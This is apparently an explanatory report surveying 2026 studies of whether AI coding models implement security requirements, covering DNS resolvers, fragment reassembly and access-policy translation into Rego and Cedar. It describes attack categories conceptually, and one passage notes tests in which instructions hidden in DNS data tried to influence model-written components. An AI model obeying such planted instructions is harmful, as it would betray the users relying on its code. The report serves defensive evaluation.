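Veracode, which sells products for managing security risks in software, has tested successive generations of models. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that roughly 44% of tasks produced code with a known vulnerability, almost the same share as when the series began. Veracode gains customers if AI-written code looks dangerous, and it describes this lack of change as a ceiling that "won't break".

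This is compatible with the steep rise on SusVibes because the two series measure different things. Veracode's figure pools every model it tested, so weak or cheap models can hold it down while the best ones improve. The SusVibes trend follows the leading models on harder tasks, where they had more room to improve. For someone choosing a tool today, results for that particular tool are more useful, while the pooled figure better describes a market in which many people don't use the newest model.

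Researchers at Georgia Tech count real cases instead. Their Vibe Security Radar had listed 74 published vulnerabilities traceable to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026, according to *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes a security check for AI-written code. The count shows that such flaws reach released software, but we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how much AI-written software people examined. The true total must be far higher, because a flaw enters the list only if somebody finds it, publishes it under an official number and can trace the code to an AI tool. Deng and colleagues found sixteen times as many flaws in 200 applications, and most flaws in small applications like those never get an official number.

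### Why the rates differ

The 91% figure is higher than the others partly because it is a rate per application, and an application has many parts that could be flawed. Suppose an application has 24 parts, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw. The chance that at least one part is flawed is then 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. A rate per application can therefore be high even if most parts are sound. In the sample that Deng and colleagues audited, applications of up to 5,000 lines had about two flaws each and those of more than 20,000 lines had about twelve, although the larger ones had fewer flaws per line.

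Task size mainly affects results in studies that count any flaw they can find. When researchers test for one particular flaw, a larger task doesn't necessarily lower the score. Wu and colleagues applied the same security tests to tasks that required an average of 155 lines of code for a function and up to 4,120 for a source tree. Every model's joint rate was at least as high at the largest size as at the smallest. They suggest that an agent filling in a missing part of existing code tends to reproduce the old, vulnerable structure, whereas one that starts from scratch chooses its own checks.

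The choice of tasks also has a large effect. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen 3.5 35B in the same agent on AutoBaxBench and on 100 feature requests built from past vulnerabilities by the SusVibes method. On the feature requests, 58.3% of its solutions worked and 13.3% both worked and were secure. This means 23% of its working solutions were secure, compared with 55% on AutoBaxBench, even though more of its solutions worked on the feature requests. Tasks built from past vulnerabilities concentrate on situations where the obvious solution is insecure, and they cover a wider range of weaknesses.

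When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt asking for secure code, the joint rate rose by at least 15 percentage points for three of the four models they retested. SusVibes prompts already include such a request, so SusVibes scores can't be compared directly with scores from prompts that don't mention security.

The method of detection can raise or lower the reported rate. A benchmark that attacks the finished program demonstrates each failure it reports, but it tests only the attacks its designers chose. An audit can find flaws that nobody anticipated, but it also produces false alarms. After removing duplicates, Deng and colleagues discarded 44% of the remaining candidates. Without that last step, they would have reported nearly 80% more flaws. Tests written for one historical fix can also fail a program that solves the problem differently. Endor Labs excludes a small number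 of tasks with such tests from its scores because, in its view, no agent could be expected to guess the details they require.

Finally, models change quickly. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked for the same feature again. With a short prompt and GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, the flaw returned in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%). It returned in 39.5% of runs with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna and 26.2% with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. An application built with a newer model would probably avoid many of these flaws, though it might contain others. Chance also affects the outcome. The researchers ran each combination of flaw and set-up three times, and in 22% of combinations the outcome differed between identical runs.

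### The share of a specification that gets implemented

None of these studies measures how much of an applicable security specification an AI implements. Suppose a standard contains 20 requirements, and one program enforces 19 of them while another enforces five. A benchmark would rate both programs insecure if an attack succeeded against each, or both secure if its tests covered only requirements that both enforce. An audit would find more flaws in the second program, but it might not link each flaw to a requirement or show how many requirements the program met. Calculating that share would require a complete list of the applicable requirements and at least one test for each.

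In a small experiment, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application, with features such as file uploads and administrator controls, in two starting projects that used different frameworks. They repeated each combination of agent and framework three times and ran 33 attack tests on the results. Of these tests, 25 checked compliance with requirements, for example that the server refuses an ordinary user who asks for an administrator's page. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, published by Amplifying, reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 met 84.7% of the requirements and Codex with GPT-5.4 met 83.3%. The framework mattered far more than the agent, with scores of 92% to 96% in one framework and 73% to 75% in the other.

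These scores are much higher than any joint rate on SusVibes, partly because they give credit for each requirement separately. A program that meets 21 of 25 requirements scores 84%, but it would fail a benchmark that required it to pass every test. The researchers also chose the 25 requirements themselves, so the scores don't measure how much of any published standard the agents met.

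## Do models build the security checks that a protocol specification states?

Models usually build the stated checks in small programs, according to the most direct test so far. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote security specifications for four network protocols, prepared at least one attack for nearly every requirement, and had AI models write the programs. They could therefore see which stated checks each program enforced. Studies of whole applications cannot show this.

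### The experiment

Li and colleagues chose network protocols because published standards state their rules, and because an attack on them consists of messages, so a script can tell whether the attacker's data got through. The models had to write four components:

- *DNS resolution* finds the numerical address that belongs to a name such as a website's, and stores the answer for later use. It must ignore forged answers.
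- *IP fragment reassembly* puts together packets that arrive in pieces. It must discard a packet whose pieces overlap, because different systems could assemble different contents from them.
- *HTTP forwarding* passes web requests on to another server. It must refuse a request that gives two conflicting lengths, because the other server might read the end of it as a second request.
- *Firewall rule matching* decides which packets to let in. It must block any packet that no rule allows.

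The 51 test cases consist of 20 functional tests, 26 attacks, and five tests of whether instructions hidden in DNS data can influence the component. The hidden instructions almost never had any influence. An attack can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the check it targets. To rule this out, the researchers wrote their own secure version of each component, in which they could switch off each check separately. Each attack had to fail against the complete version and succeed against the same version with only the target check switched off.

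All fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi 3 and DeepSeek Pro 4, ran in the same coding agent, Claude Code. Each model wrote each component three times at each of three levels of help. At the lowest level, the agent received a description of what the component must do and had one attempt, without running its code. At the middle level, it could also run five to eight functional tests and had up to three rounds of repairs. At the highest level, it also received the security specification. Of the 540 runs, 513 produced a program, and later experiments with altered specifications added 128 programs, for a total of 641. The median program in the main experiment had 224 lines of Python.

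The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded for the median model, with the range across models in brackets.

| Component | Functional description | Plus functional tests | Plus security specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS resolution | 24% (10–33%) | 26% (15–37%) | 15% (11–23%) |
| Fragment reassembly | 2% (0–9%) | 0% (0–88%) | 0% (0–19%) |
| HTTP forwarding | 0% (0–25%) | 0% (0–42%) | 0% (0–25%) |
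| Firewall | 0% (0–0%) | 0% (0–17%) | 0% (0–0%) |

With the full specification, the median model's programs blocked every attack on three of the four components. The paper's summary gives an attack success rate of "at most 4%" because it also covers a version of the experiment without code, in which the model acted as the component and answered each message itself. At the highest level, all the reassembly, HTTP and firewall programs also passed every functional test, and each model's DNS programs passed at least 88% of theirs.

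For every component except DNS, the agent always received a note listing the required security properties, even at the lowest level, so the low figures in the first two columns don't mean that models added these checks unprompted. The conversations did not include this note, so they show the effect of the specification more clearly. When the models had only the functional description, the median success rate was 50% for attacks on the firewall and 52% for attacks on reassembly. Adding the security specification cut these rates to 0% and 4%.

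One of the weaker models, Kimi 2.6, made little use of the note. Its three reassembly programs at the middle level passed all their functional tests, but 22 of 25 attacks succeeded against them. The programs sorted the pieces and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the note listed this check. With the full specification, the same model wrote an explicit overlap check, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

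### The check that no DNS program contained

DNS was the exception, mostly because of a single missing check. In an attack called cache poisoning, an attacker sends a resolver a fake reply when it asks another server for an address. If the fake arrives first and looks right, the resolver stores the attacker's address and sends later users there. To make a valid reply hard to guess, each query carries a random number that the reply must repeat, but there are only 65,536 such numbers. *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009), an RFC, therefore also requires resolvers to send queries from unpredictable ports and to check several other details of the reply, including the domain name.

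Vixie and Dagon (2008) proposed a further defence, based on capitalization, in *Use of Bit 0x20 in DNS Labels to Improve Transaction Identity*. DNS servers ignore capitalization when they look up a name, but almost all of them copy the name into the reply exactly as it came, as Dagon, Antonakakis and colleagues (2008) observed in *Increased DNS Forgery Resistance Through 0x20-Bit Encoding*. A resolver can therefore ask for "wWw.eXamPLe.oRg" and discard any reply that capitalizes the name differently. An attacker who can't see the query has to guess the capitals. Each letter doubles the number of possibilities, so a 12-letter name can be capitalized in 4,096 ways. The defence is called 0x20 after the binary digit that distinguishes capital from small letters in computer text.

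All 42 DNS programs that the models wrote with the original security specification lacked the letter-case check. They converted the name in the reply to lowercase before comparing it, which is the normal way to compare DNS names but discards the information the check depends on. But most of the models could name the check when asked. Li and colleagues had separately asked each model which security checks a resolver needs, without giving it any documents. Of the 14 models that managed to write a DNS program, 13 named the letter-case check in at least one of three answers, and 11 named it in at least two.

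This result is less damning than it sounds, because Li and colleagues deliberately left the check out of the security specification. It appeared only in the protocol document, in a one-line note about a field. The RFC by Hubert and van Mook doesn't include the check either. It requires the name to match but doesn't mention letter case. Vixie and Dagon's draft expired without becoming an RFC, which SIDN's *Google enables case randomisation security on all its public DNS resolvers* attributes to a lack of interest.

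Widely used resolvers written before AI coding tools differ on this point too. *Google Public DNS has enabled case randomization globally* (Chi, 2023) reported that the check protected over 90% of the queries that Google's service sent to other servers over UDP, the usual transport for DNS. But Google had to exempt some servers that don't return the name correctly (Chi, 2022, *Google Public DNS plans to enable case randomization for cache poisoning protection*). SIDN found that BIND, another resolver, did not support the check. *DNS-0x20 encoding reduces cache hit count* (Retter, 2025) quotes the sample configuration of a third, Unbound, which labels the feature experimental and shows it switched off. A programmer could therefore know about this defence and reasonably leave it out. The result for the 42 programs shows that models don't add a defence just because they can name it, but it doesn't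 show them ignoring a requirement.

The next most common failure is a better example of a fidelity gap. Every DNS answer comes with a time to live, which sets how long the resolver keeps it. The security specification required an upper limit on this value, since a false answer with a very long time to live could stay in the resolver's memory almost indefinitely. Of the 41 programs, 10, from seven models, stored the value unchanged, so the attack on this rule succeeded against them. The functional tests checked that stored answers expired on time but not that the resolver enforced a limit, so a program that accepted any value passed.

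Six of the 14 models wrote DNS programs that withstood every attack on a requirement stated in the specification. Of the nine DNS attacks, only the letter-case attack succeeded against these programs, an attack success rate of 11%.

### Predicting the code from the model's answers

Asking a model which checks are needed was a poor way to predict which ones its program would contain. Li and colleagues compared models' answers with their programs for five checks, across 68 combinations of model and check. The program lacked the check in 26 of these, and in 22 of the 26 the model had named it in most of its answers. The letter-case check accounts for 14 of the 26, but the pattern holds without it, since the models had named the missing check in 11 of the other 12. The answers may overstate what a model can recall while writing code, because the researchers counted any mention that matched certain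 keywords and because listing checks is easier than remembering each one during a task. Still, a developer who doesn't know the protocol, as with Cloudflare's Matrix server, would learn little about the code by asking the model what it should contain.

Having the model play the resolver in a conversation was more informative. When the models had the full specification, the conversations revealed 14 of the 17 DNS weaknesses that the same models had in most of their programs, and raised four false alarms among 98 safe cases. In conversation, 14 of the 15 models usually applied the limit on the time to live, including most of the models whose programs left it out.

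In a conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly listed the number of its pending query but then accepted a fake reply with a different number. The program it wrote blocked the same attack because the code looked up the number of every reply. The code runs that check every time, whereas a model in a conversation has to apply the rule again with each message.

### Three changes to the specification

To test how much a specification's wording matters, Li and colleagues changed it in three ways and had models write the programs again.

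The researchers first added a paragraph describing the missing letter-case check. It required the resolver to randomize the capitalization of every query and drop any reply that did not match exactly. The attack had succeeded against all 42 earlier programs, but only 13 of the 38 new ones (34%). Attacks on the time-to-live limit, which the new paragraph didn't mention, succeeded 24% of the time both before and after the change.

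The improvement is far too large to be chance, but stating the requirement did not guarantee that a model would build the check correctly. Five models built it correctly in all three attempts, while Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax 2.5 failed to in all three. MiniMax 2.5 was the only model that had never named the check when asked. DeepSeek Pro 4, which had finished every time under the original specification, ran out of time on all three attempts under the longer one.

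A resolver should accept information from a server only about the part of the naming system that server is responsible for, known as its *bailiwick*. The specification stated this rule in general terms, but attacks using replies that claimed authority over an unrelated domain still occasionally succeeded. The researchers next added a worked example of such a reply and tested the revised specification on the four Claude models. The attack succeeded against 2 of 12 programs before the change and 2 of 12 after it.

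Li and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty implementing this rule, however clearly it is stated. The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Even if the example had eliminated the failures, a fall from two in twelve to none could easily have been due to chance. The models had also implemented the rule well enough to block the attack in the other ten programs.

The last experiment removed rules from the reassembly specification, whose seven rules covered all nine attacks. One version omitted the rule against overlapping pieces, and the other omitted the rule that the first piece must be large enough to hold the header with the port numbers, which a firewall needs to see. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

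| Attacks | Full specification | Without overlap rule | Without first-piece rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping pieces | 0 of 84 | 4 of 76 | 2 of 78 |
| First piece too small | 3 of 42 | 6 of 39 | 6 of 39 |
| All nine attacks | 9 of 378 (2%) | 21 of 349 (6%) | 18 of 351 (5%) |

Deleting either rule also seems to have weakened the other check. Li and colleagues offer no explanation and treat this as an observation that needs confirming, because the differences are no longer statistically significant once they correct for the ten or so tests they ran.

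Deleting rules also had surprisingly little effect on whether programs enforced them. Without the overlap rule, 72 of 76 overlap attacks still failed, although no program had included the letter-case check unasked. Models may treat the overlap check as a normal part of the job because an RFC requires systems to discard overlapping pieces. The agents may also have read the rule in the note accompanying the task, which originally listed it. Li and colleagues describe deleting the rule only from the security specification, so they may have left the note unchanged.

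### Reading the standards themselves

The conditions in this study favoured the models. Each program was a single short file. Messages arrived in JSON, a text format for data, so the programs never had to interpret raw bytes, a common source of flaws in real protocol software. The researchers chose four well-studied protocols and based the attacks on known types, so a program that blocked these attacks might fail against a variant. All the models used the same agent, and results could differ with another, especially for models not made by the agent's developer. Most importantly, somebody had already extracted the security rules from the standards and listed them, whereas a developer who gives an agent an RFC expects it to find the rules as well as implement them.

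Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested part of that skill in *RFCLLM*. They described 16 protocols as state machines with a total of 334 transitions and put 1,482 questions about them to eight models. The models had to say what a party does next in a given situation, what conditions move it from one state to another, which state it was in before, and what paths lead from one state to another. They answered every question in four settings: with a complete table of transitions, with RFC passages selected by a person, with passages selected by a model, and from memory.

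Averaged over the four test setups, the models named the next state correctly 80% of the time, the actions 46% of the time and the conditions for a transition 36% of the time. On questions about transition conditions, they scored 69% to 92% when given the table, but 19% to 29% when given passages selected by a person. Security checks are often conditions of this kind, such as "accept this message only if A and B hold". A typical error was to give A and leave out B, and code based on that answer would accept messages that satisfy only A. Omissions were also common on questions about paths, where the models missed valid paths more often than they invented false ones.

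Some misreadings come from ambiguous wording in the standard. In one situation, the RFC for SCTP, a protocol for carrying data between two computers, requires a computer to reply with the "same parameters" it sent earlier. Each side of an SCTP connection marks its messages with a tag that the other side chose. A reader who overlooks this could put the wrong tag in the reply, which could let an attacker take over the connection.

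The difference between the table and the passages probably exaggerates how badly models read. The expected answers came from the same state machines as the table, so a model given the table could repeat the expected wording, while a model given the RFC had to produce an equivalent description. One researcher prepared all the state machines, and another expert might have divided some conditions differently. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. No model wrote code, so the study can't show how often a misreading leads to a missing check.

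### Following a formal grammar

A formal specification avoids the ambiguity of prose, but a model may still not follow it. Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, worked with a widely used format for digital signatures. The format prescribes fixed bytes, padding whose length the program must calculate, and a short fingerprint of the signed message. Software that verifies signatures must reject any that deviate from this format, because a verifier that allows deviations might accept a forgery.

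Kozyreva and Hoque wanted malformed messages to test 48 existing implementations. They wrote the message format as a grammar of 20 rules and eight constraints, then generated 1,500 altered versions of it. For each version, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a Python script to produce messages that followed the altered grammar. After repairs to 55 scripts that crashed, 99.8% of the scripts ran successfully, but only 17.5% followed the grammar faithfully.

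| Result | Share of 1,500 scripts |
|---|---|
| Followed the grammar faithfully | 17.5% |
| Followed it in part; the grammar contradicted itself | 29.3% |
| Miscalculated the padding | 26.8% |
| Followed it in part for no apparent reason | 18.0% |
| Produced random strings | 7.1% |
| Ignored the alteration and used the standard format | 1.1% |
| No working script | 0.2% |

The 17.5% figure does not measure how often today's coding agents implement a standard correctly. Some of the grammars contradicted themselves, so no programmer could have satisfied them, and excluding those cases raises the faithful share to about 25%. The prompt also told the model to ignore constraints it could not enforce and to print random strings if all else failed, so some of the scripts were unfaithful because the model followed instructions. The model, GPT-5-nano, was far from the strongest available, and it received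 feedback only when a script crashed. The scripts also had to produce messages, which is a different task from checking them.

The experiment does show that a successful run is weak evidence of fidelity. Almost all the unfaithful scripts produced varied output, as a correct script would, so a quick look at the results would not have exposed them. Many of the errors were in arithmetic. *SeriCrypt* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model extract only the rules, which a conventional program then carries out, so the model does not have to do such calculations.

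Scripts rarely ignored the alteration overall, but they did so in 8.1% of the 99 cases where only a constraint had changed. Kozyreva and Hoque suspect that the model recognised the familiar format and reproduced what it had learned. An organisation whose rules are stricter than a well-known standard could have the same problem if a model implements the standard instead.

Despite the many faulty scripts, the tests reproduced 10 of 13 known kinds of violation in the existing implementations, including all five that could allow forged signatures. They also revealed a new one in the cryptographic library LibTomCrypt, which accepted a message without its required first byte. The researchers traced the three missed violations to the model, because the altered grammars specified the right test messages but the scripts did not produce them. If these violations had not already been known, the implementations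 would have appeared to pass.

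## What is lost when written access rules are turned into policy code?

A written access rule is usually much shorter than a protocol standard, but a model can still lose part of it when translating it into policy code. If a model drops the word "assigned" from a hospital's rule that "the assigned nurse may read the patient's record", every nurse in the hospital can read every patient's record. The code still runs, and the assigned nurses notice nothing wrong. In 2026, several research teams measured how well models translate such rules. Their figures range from 15% to more than 95%, partly because they define a "correct" policy differently.

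### How a policy engine decides

A *policy engine* is a program that decides access requests for other programs. When somebody tries to open a patient's record, the hospital's application sends the engine a request that identifies the person, the action and the record. The engine checks the request against the rules and returns a decision, which the application enforces. This keeps the rules in one place, where people can read and change them without searching the application's code.

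Policy authors usually want the engine to *deny by default*, meaning it refuses any request that no rule allows. Cedar always does this. Its policies consist of `permit` and `forbid` rules, and it allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does.

Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, leaves more to the author. A Rego rule gives a value to a name, and applications commonly query the value of `allow`. To get deny by default, the author writes `default allow := false`. Without this line, `allow` has no value when no rule matches, and whether the user gets in depends on how the application handles a missing value. Rego also has no built-in counterpart to `forbid`. An author can write a rule named `deny`, but it blocks nothing unless the `allow` rule or the application checks it.

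### The nurse rule in code

This Rego translation of the hospital's rule is unfaithful:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.subject.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "patient_record"
}
```

The faithful version has one more condition:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.subject.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "patient_record"
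    input.resource.assigned_nurse == input.subject.id
}
```

Every condition between the braces must hold for the rule to apply. Suppose Ana is the nurse assigned to a patient, and Ben, a nurse on another ward, asks to read that patient's record. Ben has the role "nurse", the action is "read" and the resource is a patient record, so all three conditions of the first rule hold and Ben gets the record. The second rule also requires the assigned nurse, "ana", to match the person asking, "ben". They do not match and no other rule applies, so `allow` keeps its default value of false. Ana's request succeeds under both rules, so a functional test that uses her account gives the same result for both.

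In Cedar, the faithful rule is:

```cedar
permit (principal is Nurse, action == Action::"read", resource is PatientRecord)
when { resource.assignedNurse == principal };
```

Without the `when` clause, this rule also covers every nurse. The clause works only if the application gives the engine the name of the nurse assigned to the record. A Cedar *schema* lists the types of people and objects that rules can refer to, along with their attributes. If the schema can represent who is a nurse but not which nurse is assigned to a record, nobody can write a faithful rule with it.

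*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) lists this replacement of a particular person by a role among four recurring failures. The others are dropping a qualifier such as "for their team", leaving out a deny rule, and leaving out the default line. None of the four stops the policy from compiling. Proving that the engine works correctly would not help, because the error is in the policy it applies.

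### A single prompt and a staged pipeline

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who work at Apple, took 372 written rules from ACRE, an existing research collection, and had Claude translate each one into Rego in two ways. In the first, they used a single prompt to request valid Rego that denied access by default and preserved the rule's meaning. In the second, Claude split each sentence into parts, such as the subject, action, resource and condition, before writing any code. An automated pipeline then compiled the code, checked its style and returned any errors to Claude for up to three rounds of repair. The pipeline also searched the original sentence for wording about ownership ("their own records") or status ("pending"), and sent the policy back if the matching condition was missing. They do not say which version of Claude they used.

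The single prompt produced a correct policy for 15.3% of the rules and the pipeline for 50.3%. Most of this gap comes from how many rules each method translated, rather than from lost meaning. The single prompt produced code for only 77 of the 372 rules, while the pipeline accepted 206 and rejected the rest as lacking a clear subject, action or resource. On the 77 rules that both methods translated, 74.0% of the single-prompt policies were correct, against 90.9% of the pipeline's. A permission that never becomes code is also a failure, but under deny by default it keeps people out, and they will complain when they can't do their work.

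The researchers also looked for particular parts of the rules in those 77 pairs of policies.

| Required part | Missing with single prompt | Missing with pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership condition | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 |
| Status condition | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 9 |
| Deny rule | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 8 |

These counts are too small to support a general rate, since the 60% represents only three policies. The pipeline's two zeros are also unsurprising, because it searches for this kind of wording. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy don't describe a similar search for assignments, so in the nurse example the pipeline would depend on Claude to keep the condition.

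Their definition of "correct" is also generous. A policy had to compile, pass the style check, and pass a positive and a negative test, but the pipeline builds these tests partly from the rule it is testing. If the request in a negative test meets every condition of the rule, the pipeline treats the test as faulty and changes the request. Suppose the model proposed the ideal negative test for the nurse rule, a request from Ben. The unfaithful rule would allow it, so the pipeline would change the request, perhaps by giving Ben a different role, and the policy would pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't establish that a policy means the same as the original sentence.

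*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes an earlier version of the pipeline, which had the same weakness. Its policies passed 98.9% of their negative tests and 82.2% of their positive ones. Like a security-only rate, the negative-test figure means little on its own, because a policy that refused everybody would pass every negative test.

### When a missing deny rule matters

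The count of missing deny rules should be interpreted differently from the other two. For a prohibition such as "nurses are not allowed to change prescriptions", the single prompt often produced `default allow := false` and no active deny rule. On its own, such a policy refuses every request, including a nurse's request to change a prescription, although Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe it as failing to prohibit the action. The missing deny rule matters only when another rule permits the action.

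Suppose the hospital later adds the rule "clinical staff may change prescriptions", and nurses count as clinical staff. If the policy contains a Cedar `forbid` rule for nurses, they still can't change prescriptions. If it relies only on deny by default, the new rule lets nurses change them, and the original prohibition is lost. In Rego, even an explicit `deny` rule prevents this only if the final decision depends on it.

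The five missing deny rules are therefore latent faults. They are worth fixing because organisations combine many rules in one policy, but the 62.5% figure doesn't mean that five of the eight policies allow forbidden actions.

### Settling the meaning before writing the policy

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, present a system that settles what the requirements mean before a model writes the policy. For the nurse rule, it would work roughly like this:

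1. A model proposes a schema in small pieces, including an attribute for each record's assigned nurse. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
2. The model works out which requests each sentence affects. If the document doesn't say whether its list of permissions is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.
3. The model writes each requirement as a short Cedar condition, here `resource.assignedNurse == principal`. The reviewer sees it in plain English beside the original sentence.
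4. From the approved conditions, AutoCedar calculates a *floor*, the requests that the policy must allow, and a *ceiling*, the most that it may allow. If the list of permissions is complete, both contain only requests from the assigned nurse.
5. A model writes the policy, and a verifier compares it with the floor and the ceiling. The verifier turns the comparison into a logical formula, so it covers every possible request instead of a sample.

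If the model wrote the rule for every nurse, the policy would exceed the ceiling. The verifier would return a counterexample, such as Ben reading a record assigned to Ana, and AutoCedar would prompt the model to tighten the policy. The model can try again but can't change the floor or the ceiling.

To measure the benefit, the researchers prepared 200 written requirements, each with a schema and a reference policy. GPT-6-Luna wrote policies both directly from the requirement and schema and as part of AutoCedar. A policy counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference, which the verifier can determine. Direct generation produced a correct policy in 132 cases (66.0%) and AutoCedar in 178 (89.0%).

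AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 satisfied their floors and ceilings. Nineteen still differed from the reference because the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of those, the floor required access that the reference policy denied, so the mistake came before the model wrote the policy. Writing code to fit a given target is much easier. In a separate test with targets supplied in advance, GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each succeeded on all 221 tasks, in fewer than three attempts on average.

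A human reviewer might catch a wrong target by reading the small conditions one at a time, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers. They also generated the 200 requirements from structured descriptions, so the requirements are more explicit than real documents tend to be.

A second experiment used requirements documents from three existing systems. Each method produced its own schema and policy for each document. The researchers had 316 access requests and tested each policy on the ones its schema could express. The table shows how many of these each policy decided correctly.

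| Document | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 42 of 47 | 58 of 58 |
| Conference management | 16 of 17 | 31 of 31 |
| Health records | 51 of 189 | 179 of 181 |
| Total | 109 of 253 | 268 of 270 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the health records. The directly generated schema for them used generic resources and broad actions. It could express slightly more requests than AutoCedar's schema, but it lacked distinctions that the rules depended on. A schema would have a similar gap if it recorded who is a nurse but not which patients each nurse cares for. The directly generated schema and its policy produced 138 of the 144 wrong decisions. On the other two documents, direct generation decided 58 of 64 requests correctly, so its overall score of 43% is a poor guide to how it would do on another document.

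### Other ways to judge a translation

Scores drop sharply when a model has one attempt to write a policy that passes a full set of checks. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, used AutoCedar to generate floors, ceilings and related checks for 375 invented scenarios, and counted a policy as correct only if it passed every check. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar for more than 97% of the scenarios, but only 33.6% and 30.7% of their policies were correct. The high share of valid code suggests that Claude's failure to produce Rego for most of the ACRE rules was specific to that experiment.

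In one scenario, finance managers may make payments only in business hours and only for approved invoices, but requests from the company network don't require the approval. A natural translation puts the network exception in a separate `permit` rule. If that rule doesn't repeat the business-hours restriction, managers on the company network can make payments at night. Granting too much access was the more common error. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks against excessive access and 20.3% of the checks for required access, and Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively.

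The low scores may partly reflect ambiguous requirements. GPT-5.5 helped write both the scenarios and the checks, and Zhou and colleagues reviewed only a sample of them for faithfulness. A newer model could therefore lose marks for reading a sentence differently from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 itself scored 38.1%, more than either newer model, although it wrote invalid Cedar more often. The researchers leave it out of their comparisons because it helped build the test. The same doubt applies to their own small model, which scored 46.9% after training on scenarios from the same source.

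Their experiment with feedback is more convincing. An earlier version of the small model solved 42.9% of the scenarios at first. It reached 64.0% after one revision when the researchers told it which checks had failed and gave it counterexamples, and 45.3% when they told it only that its policy was wrong.

Many projects have no written access rules to translate. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models infer policies from the code, comments and documentation of 228 public software projects. Other models wrote test requests from the same material, and the score was the share of requests on which policy and test agreed. The paper did not use the developers' own policies as the standard, partly because 40.6% to 55.7% of them, depending on the policy language, failed that language's validator. Agreement was 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar, 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego, and 98.2% to 99.6%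 for OpenFGA, a language that bases access on relationships such as ownership. Two people reviewed 390 of the tests and found 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct, depending on the language.

A generated policy can agree with every test and still allow more access than the developers' policy. In one photo-sharing application, the developers' policy let a single named user view an album. The generated policy let any logged-in user view it, and it agreed with all 16 tests. Giving every nurse access meant for one nurse would be the same kind of change. Mostofa and colleagues regard the photo-sharing change as a useful generalisation, and they may be right, since the album's name contains the word "Public". But the tests could not show whether the wider access was appropriate, because the models that wrote them had not seen the original restriction either.

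A reader can also compare each rule with its sentence. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, did this for 714 sentences, with a language model's help and without knowing which system had produced each output. In their system, a model fills in a template for each sentence, and a conventional program then builds a policy graph in the format of Next Generation Access Control, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They judged 95.7% of the outputs faithful, but only 77.0% had no problems. The other faithful outputs had minor problems, such as a name that is too general, which can make an access rule grant too much access.

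The team's earlier system, Text2NGAC, relied on five tests of the finished graph, including one that checked whether each rule linked the right kinds of items. To evaluate these tests, the researchers planted 120 errors that made a permission too broad, for example by replacing a patient's medical identifier with the whole patient record. The tests caught only 11 of them (9.2%), because a graph with an overly broad rule is still well formed.

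The newer system translates each rule back into English and uses a model to check whether the original sentence states it. This check caught 109 of the 120 planted errors and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the correct permissions. On the system's own output, this check and a few simple rules flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with real errors.

The rule for every nurse would fare differently under each definition of "correct".

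| Study | A policy is correct if | Would the rule for every nurse pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | It compiles and passes a style check and generated tests | Probably, because the pipeline adjusts the tests to fit the rule |
| Vatsa and colleagues (200 cases) | It allows exactly the same requests as a reference policy | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | It passes every generated check | Only if the checks leave out the assignment too |
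| Mostofa and colleagues | It agrees with another model's test requests | Yes, unless a test involves an unassigned nurse |
| Habib and colleagues | A reader finds no more than a minor difference from the sentence | Only if the reader considers "nurse" merely too general |

### Conditions that the engine cannot check

A condition can also be lost after a model has translated it correctly. Habib and colleagues loaded their policies into NIST's Policy Machine, the standard's reference software, which cannot evaluate conditions such as "until registration closes". Their first export therefore granted conditional permissions at all times, making 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) broader than the policy allowed.

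They recommend a stricter export that leaves conditional permissions out of the engine and lists them for the application to handle. The engine then denies requests that depend on those permissions, which prevents the excess access. But this moves the condition back into ordinary application code, where a programmer or coding agent has to remember to write the check.

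## Do human programmers leave out fewer requirements?

Human programmers also forget security checks, so a failure rate for AI-written code is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Studies of long-lived software show that programmers often departed from the standards they were supposed to follow. Studies that compare people and AI directly have conflicting results, and none establishes that either group leaves out fewer security requirements.

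### Software that people have maintained for years

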